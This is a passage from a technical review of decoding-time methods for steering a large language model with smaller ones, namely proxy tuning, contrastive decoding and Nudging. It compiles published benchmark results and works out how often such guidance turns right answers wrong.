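The tuned guide is the more accurate model in every row, so none of these results shows a weaker model guiding a stronger one. In three of the four programming rows, the combination does worse than the guide alone. The guided 13-billion-parameter model, for example, scores 65.7% on CodexEval, while the guide scores 68.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that general training at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised in code. An operator with those scores would do better to use the guide alone. The programming scores also count the best of ten attempts, so some losses may not show up in them.

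Liu and colleagues didn't count how often proxy tuning turned right answers wrong, and bounds calculated from the average scores are too wide to help. One comparison suggests that proxy tuning left some of the large model's knowledge unused. When they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on trivia with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights, it scored 75.3%, 12.6 points more than with proxy tuning. Some of that gain may be new learning from the 88,000 training questions, but the large model probably already knew many of the additional answers it got right.

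The GPT-3.5 experiment is a better test of a weak guide. Liu and colleagues wanted to update the model on recent news and tested it on 3,531 multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 alone got 54.2% right. The guide got 28.4% before tuning and 37.2% after further training on news articles retrieved for those questions. Adding the offset raised GPT-3.5 to 56.5%, even though the tuned guide was wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions. Cancellation would produce this result if the tuned and untuned guides shared most of their mistakes and the new knowledge was in the difference between them. But the articles were chosen to fit the test, so a guide trained on ordinary news would probably help less.

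### Which tokens change

To find what the offset changes, Liu and colleagues compared the 13-billion model's probabilities with and without the chat pair. In grade-school mathematics, they split each equation in the working at the equals sign. The left side sets up the calculation, while the right side has only one correct value. Guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability it raised most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". They took this as evidence that the offset mostly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge.

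That is reassuring on average, but a change in reasoning can make a solution wrong, just as a wrong fact can. One published problem asks how much a woman earns from 16 eggs a day if she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The 13-billion model alone answered $16. With the chat guide, it set out the steps and reached the correct answer, $18. With a guide tuned on mathematics problems, it multiplied the four baking eggs by seven, wrote that 13 − 28 = 15, and answered $30. Multiplying by seven is a mistake on the left-hand side of the equation, since the arithmetic in 4 × 7 = 28 is correct.

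The offset changed the model's first choice at 13.5% of positions in mathematics, 18.0% on TruthfulQA, and up to 24.6% on a test of whether the model continues hateful text. The changes were most frequent near the start of an answer.

Liu and colleagues also varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers kept rising with α, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline to answer more often. A reply such as "I have no comment" can count as true. At the default strength, the 70-billion-parameter model's share of true answers rose from 60.0% to 92.3%, while its share of informative answers fell from 93.6% to 92.8%. That fall is a net loss of about seven informative answers, which a score for truth alone would not show.

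### When the combination does worse than its parts

The clearest evidence of damage comes from Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, who used plain proxy tuning as a baseline for their own method. They ran it on eleven language tasks with four pairs of models. These are the average accuracies, with the small model fully fine-tuned in the third column:

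| Large model, with size of guide | Large model alone | Small tuned model alone | Proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, guide 7B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, guide 7B v0.1 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, guide 14B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, guide 8B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 |

The gain is largest for the least accurate large model, and the most accurate one gets slightly worse. This fits the break-even rule, under which the same guide does more harm as the model it steers improves, though the guides also differ here. In all four cases, the small tuned model would have done better on average by itself.

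Changes on individual tasks were much larger than the Qwen3 average suggests. Guidance improved accuracy on five tasks, lowered it on five and left one unchanged. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3% on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and from 96.4% to 86.2% on CoPA, where it picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. Xie and colleagues don't report overwrites, but the accuracies are high enough to bound them narrowly. The large model alone got 482 of CoPA's 500 test questions right, and guidance must have overwritten between 51 and 69 of those answers, or 11% to 14%. On CoLA, it must have overwritten between 18% and 36% of the right answers. The DeepSeek pair also lost at least 15% of its right answers on CoPA, although its average over the eleven tasks rose by eight points.

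The Qwen3 losses occurred even though the small guide was accurate. Fully tuned for each task, the 8-billion model scored 85.0% on CoLA and 97.4% on CoPA, slightly above the large model. Even before tuning, it scored 83.2% and 93.6%. Yet combining three models that each got at least 83% right on CoLA gave only 69%. The last row of the table of invented guides shows how this can happen. If the untuned guide gives a right answer a very high probability and the tuned guide gives it only a fairly high one, the difference counts against that answer. Xie and colleagues didn't publish the logits, so this explanation is likely but not demonstrated. It is plausible for Qwen3 because the "untuned" guide, though not trained on the task, had already received general tuning from its developers, which tends to make models overconfident.

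The model chose each answer by a single option token, such as "Yes" or "B". This largely rules out explanations that apply to longer answers, such as lost formatting or reasoning cut off by a length limit.

The remedy is to train the guide as part of the combination. In ordinary proxy tuning, the small model is trained to answer correctly on its own and is combined with the large model only when the two are in use. *Consistent proxy tuning*, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues also tested, adds the large model's logits to the guide's during training, subtracts the untuned guide's, and penalises errors in the result. The guide therefore learns offsets that work for that particular large model. With Qwen3, this raised accuracy on CoPA to 98.2%. Nine answers were still wrong, so guidance can have turned at most nine right answers wrong, compared with at least 51 under ordinary proxy tuning.

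Consistent proxy tuning needs the large model's output for every training example, which is expensive if the owner charges for access. For Qwen3, Xie and colleagues queried the large model on only about 1.6% of the examples and used a statistical model to predict most of its logits. Average accuracy was 92.1%, slightly higher than when they queried it on every example.

### Guiding long reasoning

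The offset can do harm only once in a multiple-choice answer but thousands of times in a long chain of reasoning. ThinkLogit, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses proxy tuning to make an ordinary model reason at length. They use a tuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-parameter model that normally gives short solutions.

Guidance raised the average over eight attempts on all six tests:

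| Test | Large model alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 54.1 |

The guide was the less accurate model on AMC, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, so a weaker guide did produce a net gain on those tests. A clearer case used a large model that could already reason at length. It scored 45.8% on AIME 2024 and 35.0% on AIME 2025, against 30.0% and 23.8% for its small guide. The offset contained only the changes that a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) had made to the guide. The large model's scores rose to 47.5% and 37.9%. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the 2024 gain amounts to four more right answers in 240 attempts. Still, the result suggests that a guide can be far less accurate than the model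 it steers without lowering that model's accuracy to its own level.

The gains depend heavily on the settings. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues left the first 100 tokens of each solution unguided, because guidance from the start led to repetition. They then tried removing this delay and changing α:

| Guidance | AIME 2025 accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy | Average length on AMC (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
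| None | 8.3 | 57.2 | 835 |
| α = 1 after 100 tokens | 19.2 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| α = 1 from the start | 17.9 | 50.9 | 6,442 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Half-strength guidance was worse than none on both tests. On AMC, it must have turned at least 36% of the large model's right answers wrong. At α = 1.5 the minimum is 27%, and without the delay it is 11%. These minimums include any loss from chance variation between runs.

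The result at 0.5 is surprising because, at any single step, a smaller α can only make the offset less likely to overturn the large model's choice. But that holds only for the same preceding text, and the text can change over thousands of tokens. A half-strength offset might be enough to start the large model on a long, self-doubting solution but too weak to help it finish. Zhang and colleagues don't test that explanation. Operators can't assume that lowering α makes guidance safer, and should measure each setting separately.

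An unchanged average can hide damage here too. With a different small guide, trained by reinforcement learning, the AMC average stayed at 57.2%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts fell from 90% to 85%. At least 5% of the problems therefore went from being solved sometimes to never being solved, although on a test this small that is only a couple of problems. Gains on other problems must have offset these losses.

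A better guide helps considerably. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one, the AMC score rose from 62.2% to 69.9% and the AIME 2024 score rose from 22.5% to 35.8%.

Zhang and colleagues steered large models from three other developers by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. All three models improved on a mathematics test, but matching by spelling adds a risk, because a poor match applies the offset to the wrong token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids matching by having the models predict bytes, the small units in which computers store text. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 guided by a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned guide.

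### How long reasoning goes wrong

The 2026 version describes three ways in which guided reasoning failed:

- **Going in circles.** A geometry problem required the insight that a family of line segments traces out a curve. The guided model set up the equations correctly but missed this, and spent over 1,000 tokens deriving the same condition in different words before guessing.
- **Contradicting a correct result.** In a game where players remove one or four tokens from a pile, the model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win. When it summarised its results, it listed 21 as a losing position. That broke the repeating pattern it needed to see, and it went back to checking positions one at a time.
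- **Doubting the question and not the assumption.** In a digit puzzle, the model had to satisfy 10 × (top row) + (bottom row) = 99, where each bracket is the sum of a row. It assumed that both sums were 9. When this led to 18 = 9, it kept rereading the puzzle and never tried 8 and 19, which the puzzle's own example would have given it.

Zhang and colleagues say the guidance contributed to the first failure by keeping the model from stopping when it lacked the key idea. But reasoning models also go in circles without a guide, and the paper doesn't say whether the large model had solved any of these problems alone. So the examples show failures under guidance, but they may not be overwrites. Forking each solution just before the mistake would help settle whether they are.

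### What to log

Final answers show that an overwrite happened but not which of the three models' scores produced it. To find that out, the software should record at each step:

- the stronger model's first choice, the token actually picked, and the stronger model's logits for both;
- each guide's logits for the same two tokens, kept separately, because an offset of zero looks the same whether both guides were right or both were wrong;
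- the value of α and the position in the text.

Shen and colleagues labeled every token with the model that supplied it, which was enough because their guide replaced whole tokens. Proxy tuning blends scores, so the label has to record whether the offset changed the top choice. Where it did, the α at which the choice flipped equals the stronger model's margin between the two tokens divided by the difference in their offsets. This calculation works up to the first changed token. After that, a different α would have produced a different text, so only a new run can show what would have happened.

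If the offset changes as many tokens as it did for Liu's team, a 300-token answer will contain between 40 and 74 changes, most of them harmless. It makes sense to check first the changes that overturned the largest margins and those that affect names, numbers or the final answer. If a model's owner releases only the five most probable tokens at each step, some margins will be missing and should be recorded in the log as unknown, not as zero.

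The signs of damage depend on the kind of answer. In multiple-choice tests and short factual answers, the flip usually happens at the answer token, and breaking the scores down by task will reveal losses like the one on CoPA. In open-ended answers, a right but plain statement may turn into a refusal or a string of qualifications, so the evaluator should score usefulness separately. In long reasoning, the evaluator should record the length, any repeated passages and whether the model reached its token limit. The evaluator can also search the working for a correct answer that the model reached and then abandoned, which shows that the model had the knowledge but something later in the text led it to a different answer.

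## Subtracting a weaker model's preferences: contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding steers a stronger model away from the preferences of a weaker one, the *amateur*. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to reduce dull and repetitive text. Large language models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, but small ones do so more often, so a token is suspect if the small model gives it a higher probability than the large one does. The amateur needs no tuning, and Li and colleagues used the smallest model from the large model's family.

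O'Brien and Lewis later wrote the method in this form:

guided logit = (1 + β) × stronger model's logit − β × amateur's logit

Setting the *penalty strength* β to 0 gives no guidance, and most of their experiments set it to 0.5. The contrastive decoding formula is the proxy-tuning formula with the stronger model replacing the tuned guide and the amateur replacing the untuned one.

Subtraction alone can promote nonsense. In one example from Li and colleagues, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's figure was almost 40,000 times lower still, so the nonsense token got the highest score. The method therefore includes a *plausibility mask*, which discards any token whose probability under the stronger model is less than α times that of its first choice. The usual α is 0.1. (In proxy tuning, α was the strength of the guidance. Here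 β is the strength and α belongs to the mask.)

### How a right amateur does damage

Contrastive decoding can turn a right answer wrong when the weaker model (the amateur) is confidently right. The formula subtracts the amateur's preference, so it penalises a right token that both models favour. A confidently wrong amateur does no harm, because subtracting its preference pushes towards the right token.

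Suppose the stronger model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. With β at 0.5, the software multiplies each probability by the square root of its ratio to the amateur's probability. If the amateur gives the two tokens 0.7 and 0.05, the right token scores 0.6 × √(0.6/0.7), or about 0.56, and the wrong one scores 0.3 × √(0.3/0.05), or about 0.73. The wrong token wins. The next table keeps the stronger model fixed and varies the amateur:

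| Amateur | Its probabilities (right, wrong) | Guided scores (right, wrong) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.70, 0.05 | 0.56, 0.73 | Wrong |
| Same as the stronger model | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.30 | Right, unchanged |
| Undecided | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.30 | Right, strengthened |
| Confidently wrong | 0.05, 0.70 | 2.08, 0.20 | Right, strengthened |

At β = 0.5, the right token loses if the amateur's odds in its favour exceed the cube of the stronger model's odds. The stronger model gives it odds of 2 to 1, so the limit is 8 to 1. The amateur in the first row gives it odds of 14 to 1, so the token loses. For other values of β, the exponent is (1 + β)/β instead of 3. The limit rises to 32 to 1 at β = 0.25, where the right token wins, and drops to 4 to 1 at β = 1.

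The mask can also preserve the right answer. When α is 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 0.06 to be eligible, so the wrong token remains eligible. Raising α to 0.6 raises the threshold to 0.36, which excludes the wrong token. But a mask this strict also prevents most corrections, because the guide can then replace the stronger model's first choice only with a token at least 0.6 times as probable.

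Li and colleagues designed the mask partly to prevent this problem. Their example is the word "unicorn", which their models split into two tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the contrast between them is almost zero, lower than for some bad continuations. The mask removes every alternative, because none has a tenth of the probability of "orn". That works when the stronger model gives the right token nearly all the probability. At α = 0.1, a right token is completely safe only if it is more than ten times as probable as every rival, and many right answers have a smaller lead.

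### Better reasoning, worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis tested the method on reasoning in 2023, with an untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the stronger model and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. The models are now obsolete, but the pattern is informative:

| Test | Stronger model alone | With contrastive decoding | Right answers overwritten, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 51.0 | 56.8 | 0% |
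| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.2 | 69.9 | 3.2% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 60.0 | 57.8 | 3.7% |

The last column comes from the averages, so the true figures could be much higher. Faulty marking doesn't explain the trivia loss. O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand 100 trivia answers marked wrong from each method and found that about half were right. Correcting for this raises the two scores to roughly 85.8% and 83.7%, which leaves the gap almost as wide.

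Penalising knowledge that both models share would produce this pattern. Many trivia questions have well-known answers to which even a small model gives some probability, and answering them involves no reasoning that the contrast could improve. The gains in mathematics also depended on the model writing out its working, without which contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement.

There are hints of the same damage even in mathematics. In a sample of 100 problems, contrastive decoding was associated with fewer errors of understanding (21, down from 24) and fewer missing steps (20, down from 22), but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. On a separate test of standalone multiplications and subtractions, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.6%. These differences are small, but they make sense if the amateur can already do some of the arithmetic.

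Contrastive decoding can work worse with a better amateur. When O'Brien and Lewis replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur with a fully trained 7-billion-parameter one, the GSM8K score was 49.9%, slightly below the 51.0% without guidance. Using a copy of the same 7-billion model saved a tenth of the way through its training gave 57.0%. The fully trained amateur solves only about 11% of these problems by itself, so its own score was a poor guide to the harm it could do. It presumably predicts most of the individual tokens in a correct solution well, even though it rarely completes a whole solution without a mistake.

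### Answers too obvious to win

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call the failure "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. In their example, a question contains enough clues for even a tiny model to answer "bees". The larger model also ranks "bees" first, but it gives some probability to "invertebrates", while the tiny model gives that answer almost none. Contrastive decoding then ranks "invertebrates" first, which is a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly.

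Their explanation is that contrastive decoding estimates what a much larger model would choose. Plot a token's logit against the logarithm of model size, draw a straight line through the amateur and the stronger model, and extend it. Chang and colleagues prove that if logits really follow such lines, the guided scores are those of a larger model, apart from a change of temperature. In the notation used here, its size is

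stronger model's size × (stronger model's size / amateur's size)^β

For the 65-billion-parameter model with the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, this gives about 430 billion parameters at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1. When the trend holds, the method finds answers that only a larger model would find. But even the amateur gives an obvious answer a high probability, which leaves little room for it to rise, while a rare answer's probability can rise steeply from near zero. Extending both trends far enough ranks the rare answer above the obvious one.

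Their remedy replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off, fitted to several models of intermediate size. They then retrain the amateur so that subtracting it gives the result the curve predicts. A set of science questions called QASC gives a neat test, because the questions come with or without the facts needed to answer them. The scores below are perplexities, which fall as the model gives the right answer more probability:

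| Version of the questions | 6.9-billion model alone | Contrastive decoding | With the retrained amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the facts (harder) | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 |
| With the facts (easier) | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 |

Plain contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 62.1% to 63.3% on the harder version and only from 85.6% to 86.2% on the easier one, where the retrained amateur helped a lot. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show much net damage, since accuracy rose slightly on both versions. Chang and colleagues also chose the best penalty for each task, which an operator facing unfamiliar questions cannot do.

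### The same model with its audio removed

The amateur can be the same model as the expert, given a worse input. Lin and colleagues, who measured how many right answers stay right, tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. For the amateur, they used the same model with the audio either removed or distorted by noise. Subtracting its scores should leave the part of the answer that depends on the recording. They used a strength equivalent to β = 1 for both kinds of amateur.

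They also sorted each model's wrong answers into four types and measured how many of each type contrastive decoding repaired:

| | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired: claims that there is no audio | 41.2% | too few | too few |
| Repaired: guesses and refusals | 34.2% | too few | too few |
| Repaired: wrong answers with specific reasons | 22.8% | 18.3% | too few |
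| Repaired: wrong answers asserted without reasons | 19.1% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Right answers kept | 94.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Right answers overwritten | 5.6% | 8.9% | 6.2% |

The first two types make up about two thirds of Qwen's errors but very few of the other models'. Reasoned mistakes account for 80.5% of DeSTA's errors, and bare assertions for 99.5% of Audio Flamingo's. This explains most of the difference in how much contrastive decoding helps each model. When the amateur received no audio, Qwen's average on four listening tasks rose from 69.6% to 82.7%, while DeSTA's rose by 1.1 points and Audio Flamingo's by 2.6.

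The amateur's first words show why confident errors are harder to repair. Without audio, its most likely first word is usually "Hmm" or "Sorry". The full model tends to begin the same way when it wrongly claims to hear nothing, so the subtraction makes that opening less likely. It changed the first token in 91.5% of these cases, and 56.0% of the answers with a changed first token were correct, compared with 10.5% of the rest. For reasoned mistakes, changing the first token made almost no difference (23.6% correct against 22.6%), because the flaw came later. When the full model bluntly asserted a wrong answer, the amateur gave that answer's first token an average probability of only 0.16, so there was little to subtract.

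When contrastive decoding turned a right answer wrong, the new answer was usually the kind of error that model already made. DeSTA changed 7.2% of its right answers to wrong ones supported by reasoning, and Audio Flamingo changed 6.1% to wrong ones asserted without reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that the subtraction sometimes penalises ordinary words that the sentence needs, but they didn't test this.

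With a repair rate of 17.6% and an overwrite rate of 6.2%, Audio Flamingo's break-even accuracy, above which guidance should do more harm than good, is about 74%. Its scores on the six tasks fit that figure only partly:

| Task | Alone | Audio removed from amateur | Noise added to amateur's audio | Expected | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of speaker | 58.2 | 62.0 | 59.4 | Gain | Yes |
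| MMAR (mixed sounds, deep reasoning) | 60.8 | 61.0 | 60.0 | Gain | No clear change |
| Emotion | 61.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | Gain | Yes |
| MMAU (speech, sound and music) | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | Loss | Yes |
| Animal sounds | 84.4 | 86.8 | 87.6 | Loss | No |
| Language spoken | 93.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | Loss | No |

The rates are averages over all six tasks, and the tasks evidently differ a lot. On spoken language, the noise version left only 3.8% of answers wrong, so it overwrote at most 4.1% of the originally right answers. On the music questions within MMAU, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.4%, so it overwrote at least 7.1%. An operator using the break-even rule therefore needs both rates for their own task.

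### A push towards "yes"

The choice of amateur can bias the result. In visual contrastive decoding, which is used with models that answer questions about images, the amateur is the same model given a copy of the image covered in noise. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) reports results on yes-or-no questions where the amateur, whose image was almost entirely noise, answered "yes" only 0.3% of the time. Subtracting its scores pushes the stronger model towards "yes" whatever the image contains. As β went from 0 to 1, the share of "yes" answers rose from 42.1% to 57.8%, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.2%.

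Guidance turned far more right answers wrong than the fall in accuracy suggests. The paper also gives the F1 score, which combines missed and false "yes" answers, and the three figures together let us calculate how each kind of answer changed. Correct "no" answers fell from about 46.9% of all questions to 37.7%, so guidance turned at least 19% of them wrong. Newly correct "yes" answers offset most of this loss. The amateur had answered those lost questions correctly, if only because it answered "no" to nearly everything, and the formula penalised the stronger model for giving the same answer.

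Average accuracy can stay the same even when contrastive decoding turns right answers wrong. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that visual contrastive decoding left overall accuracy on one test unchanged at 83.1%. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.6% on questions whose right answer was "yes", but fell from 91.9% to 89.6% on the "no" questions. At least 2.4% of the originally right "no" answers must therefore have turned wrong.

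A gain on such a test may not come from better use of the image either. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), adding the same constant to every question's score raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of three contrastive methods did. When the model claimed to see an object that wasn't there, the contrast pushed it further towards that error in 96.5% of cases, so a higher contrast strength would have made the error worse. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the contrast itself, before any masking. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the amateur's logit from the stronger model's, for the right answer and for a wrong one. If the difference is larger for the wrong answer, the contrast is pushing the model towards it, even if the final answer hasn't changed.

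### Why the two models' errors have to match

Contrastive decoding relies on the amateur making the stronger model's mistakes in exaggerated form. *EpiCoDe* works out what happens when it doesn't. Treat each model's logit for a token as the ideal value plus an error. The error in the guided logit is then

(1 + β) × stronger model's error − β × amateur's error

Suppose that β is 0.5 and the amateur's errors are typically twice as large as the stronger model's. If both sets of errors follow exactly the same pattern, the guided error is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 times the original, so guidance halves it. If they are unrelated, they don't cancel, and the typical error grows to √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8 times the original. Guidance reduces the typical error only if the correlation between the two sets of errors exceeds 0.75.

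The amateur should therefore share the stronger model's errors but not its knowledge. This is difficult because a model similar enough to share the errors will usually share much of the knowledge too. Chang and colleagues point out another risk when the two models were trained on different text. If the amateur mentions one politician more often than the stronger model does, subtraction makes the stronger model favour that politician's rival, regardless of the facts.

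The experiments in *EpiCoDe* support the theory, at least for models fine-tuned on little data. The researchers fine-tuned each of four models ten times on each of three tasks, which were Chinese law, mathematics and logic questions. Plain contrastive decoding, with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning as the amateur, improved accuracy in 95 of the 120 runs. Most of the failures were in mathematics, where two of the models improved in only four of their ten runs. The average losses were small, at most 0.4 points. A separate test used an enhanced version of the fine-tuned model as the stronger model and the original model, from before fine-tuning, as the amateur. This pair often did worse than the ordinary fine-tuned model alone, especially in mathematics.

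The gains also depended on difficulty. When the researchers divided the law questions into thirds by the length of the model's reasoning, contrastive decoding raised accuracy on the hardest third by 1.4 to 2.0 points. On the easiest third, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5. This agrees with the results on obvious answers, because an amateur model is most likely to be right on easy questions.

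Those findings seem to conflict with the earlier success of an amateur taken from a tenth of the way through training. The amount of training data may explain the difference. A model partway through training on a trillion tokens probably already behaves much like the finished one, while a few steps of fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's errors unpredictably. Neither result shows how to choose an amateur without testing it.

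### Too much strength

A higher β lets the amateur overturn larger margins, and accuracy can drop suddenly as a result. For the 65-billion LLaMA on GSM8K, O'Brien and Lewis measured 51.0% without guidance, 57.7% at β = 0.25, 56.8% at 0.5 and 44.6% at 1. At β = 1, at least 12.5% of the answers that were right without guidance must have become wrong. The three smaller LLaMA models scored higher at β = 1 than without guidance, by 0.3, 3.4 and 6.8 points, so a β that improves one model's accuracy may reduce that of a more capable model.

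Some methods remove the leading 1 from the formula, so that the two models' scores count equally. This is the limit as β grows without bound. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, DoLa, which uses an earlier layer of the same model as the amateur. With DoLa, Audio Flamingo's accuracy on animal sounds fell from 84.4% to 67.0%, so it lost at least 20.6% of its right answers. The subtraction may have been too strong, or the earlier layer may be a bad amateur.

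Recent evidence on strength comes from *looped transformers*, models that run the same layers several times before choosing each token. The scores after the first pass are less accurate than the final ones, so they can serve as an amateur with almost no extra computation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on four families of models in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*. With β at 0.5, the method raised one 2.6-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 61.9% to 70.6%.

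They also report how many multiple-choice answers changed, which puts a useful ceiling on the overwrites. These are the results at β = 0.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Answers changed | Net gain (points) | Right answers overwritten, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 66.2 | 5.8% | 2.6 | 2.4% |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 60.4 | 6.6% | 2.1 | 3.7% |
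| Parcae, 1.3 billion | 40.4 | 8.8% | 3.5 | 6.6% |
| Huginn, 3.5 billion | 37.5 | 14.9% | 3.1 | 15.8% |

The true rates are probably lower, because some changes will have replaced one wrong answer with another. Nearly all the gain came from questions where the model's two leading options were close. Raising β to 1 changed more of the smaller Ouro model's answers (9.0%) but reduced the gain on the least confident fifth of questions from 6.4 points to 3.9.

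Guidance lowers accuracy on written solutions at much lower strengths than on multiple-choice questions. The smaller Ouro model's GSM8K score rose from 75.8% without guidance to 77.5% at β = 0.3, but it was 8 points below the unguided score at 0.8 and 20 points below at 1.0. Guidance must therefore have turned at least a tenth of the model's right answers wrong at 0.8, and at least a quarter at 1.0. On a programming test, the losses at the same two strengths were 10 and 22 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the greater sensitivity of written solutions to early changes that compound over a long solution. A strength tuned on multiple-choice questions is therefore likely to be too high for written answers.

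Even at moderate strength, contrastive decoding can lower accuracy. With a looped version of Qwen3 and β at 0.4, the average score on AIME 2024 fell from 64.8% to 61.9%, so at least 4.5% of the right attempts were lost. The loss again didn't show up in a more lenient measure, the estimated chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts, which rose from 82.9% to 86.2%.

In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) looked at which tokens the contrast affects. They tested a similar method on Huginn, at a strength equivalent to about 0.43. For most tokens, the margin between the model's first and second choices grows with each pass, and the contrast doesn't change the first choice. But for 10% to 15% of tokens, the margin peaks early and then shrinks somewhat. The contrast is most likely to change these tokens, which include many numbers, arithmetic signs and words such as "So" that begin a new step.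 Applying the contrast to these tokens alone gained 2.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 3.2 when it was applied to all tokens.

Mistakes in these tokens also do the most damage. When Yu and colleagues replaced some of them at random, 52.9% of the originally correct GSM8K solutions became wrong, compared with 31.3% when they replaced other tokens. The subtraction can repair a solution at the point where it would have failed if the early confidence was misplaced, but it can ruin a correct solution if the first pass had already found the right token and later passes only became less sure of it. The formula treats both cases the same way because it uses only the two sets of scores, with no information about which token is right.

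## Letting a smaller model insert words: guided decoding

A guide that adds or subtracts logits changes the stronger model's choice only when the adjustment exceeds the margin, but a guide that inserts words doesn't have this limit, because its words go straight into the text and the stronger model continues from there. In Nudging, the guide inserts single words throughout the answer, and in Weak-to-Strong Decoding it drafts the opening.

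### How Nudging works

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, pair a large untuned model with a small "aligned" one, which here means a model tuned to follow instructions. The software works as follows:

1. The large model writes one token at a time while the probability of its first choice stays above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When that probability falls below the threshold, the small model continues the text for up to 16 tokens.
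3. The software keeps the first word of that continuation and discards the rest. If the continuation reaches the end of the answer, the software keeps all of it and stops.
4. Otherwise the large model resumes from the extended text.

The threshold relies on a pattern that Fei and colleagues found in untuned models. On mathematics problems, when the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the tuned version's top token was different more than 90% of the time. Low confidence therefore marks many of the places where tuning would change the text. The words the guide inserts there usually make up about a tenth of the answer, and most are formatting or transitions, such as "1." or "Great".

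But the large model's top probability can be low because there are several equally good ways to start a sentence, or because the model is uncertain about a fact. The rule treats both cases alike, and it ignores the margin between the top token and its nearest rival. It replaces a correct token with a probability of 0.38 even if the nearest rival has only 0.05, but keeps a token with 0.41 when the rival has 0.40. The software also accepts the guide's word even when the guide gives that word a low probability.

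### Losses where the guide was weaker

Fei and colleagues tested three pairs of models on eleven tasks, which gives 33 combinations. Nudging beat the large model alone in 28, tied in one and did worse in four. Most of the gains say little about weak guides, because the large untuned model was more accurate than its small tuned guide in only ten of the 33. All four losses were among those ten:

| Large model, with guide | Task | Large model alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Right answers overwritten, at least |
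|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, guide 7B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 3.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, guide 7B | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 62.7 | 50.4 | 60.0 | 4.3% |
| OLMo 7B, guide 1B | CommonsenseQA | 71.0 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 3.5% |
| OLMo 7B, guide 1B | Working out dates | 15.2 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 61% |

For Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge, the averages are consistent with an overwrite rate as high as 31%. Chance may also explain some of the smaller losses. The net loss on ARC-Challenge was 24 answers in 1,000, which would be significant by the usual test only if guidance switched fewer than about 150 answers between right and wrong.

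A later pair, the untuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and a tuned guide with 8 billion, lost more on the same two tasks. Guidance lowered the larger model's score from 89.6% to 84.3% on ARC-Challenge and from 63.5% to 57.9% on StrategyQA, so it turned at least 5.9% and 8.8% of that model's right answers wrong. On many other tasks the guide did better alone than the pair did. For example, it solved 73.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, while the pair solved 68.5%.

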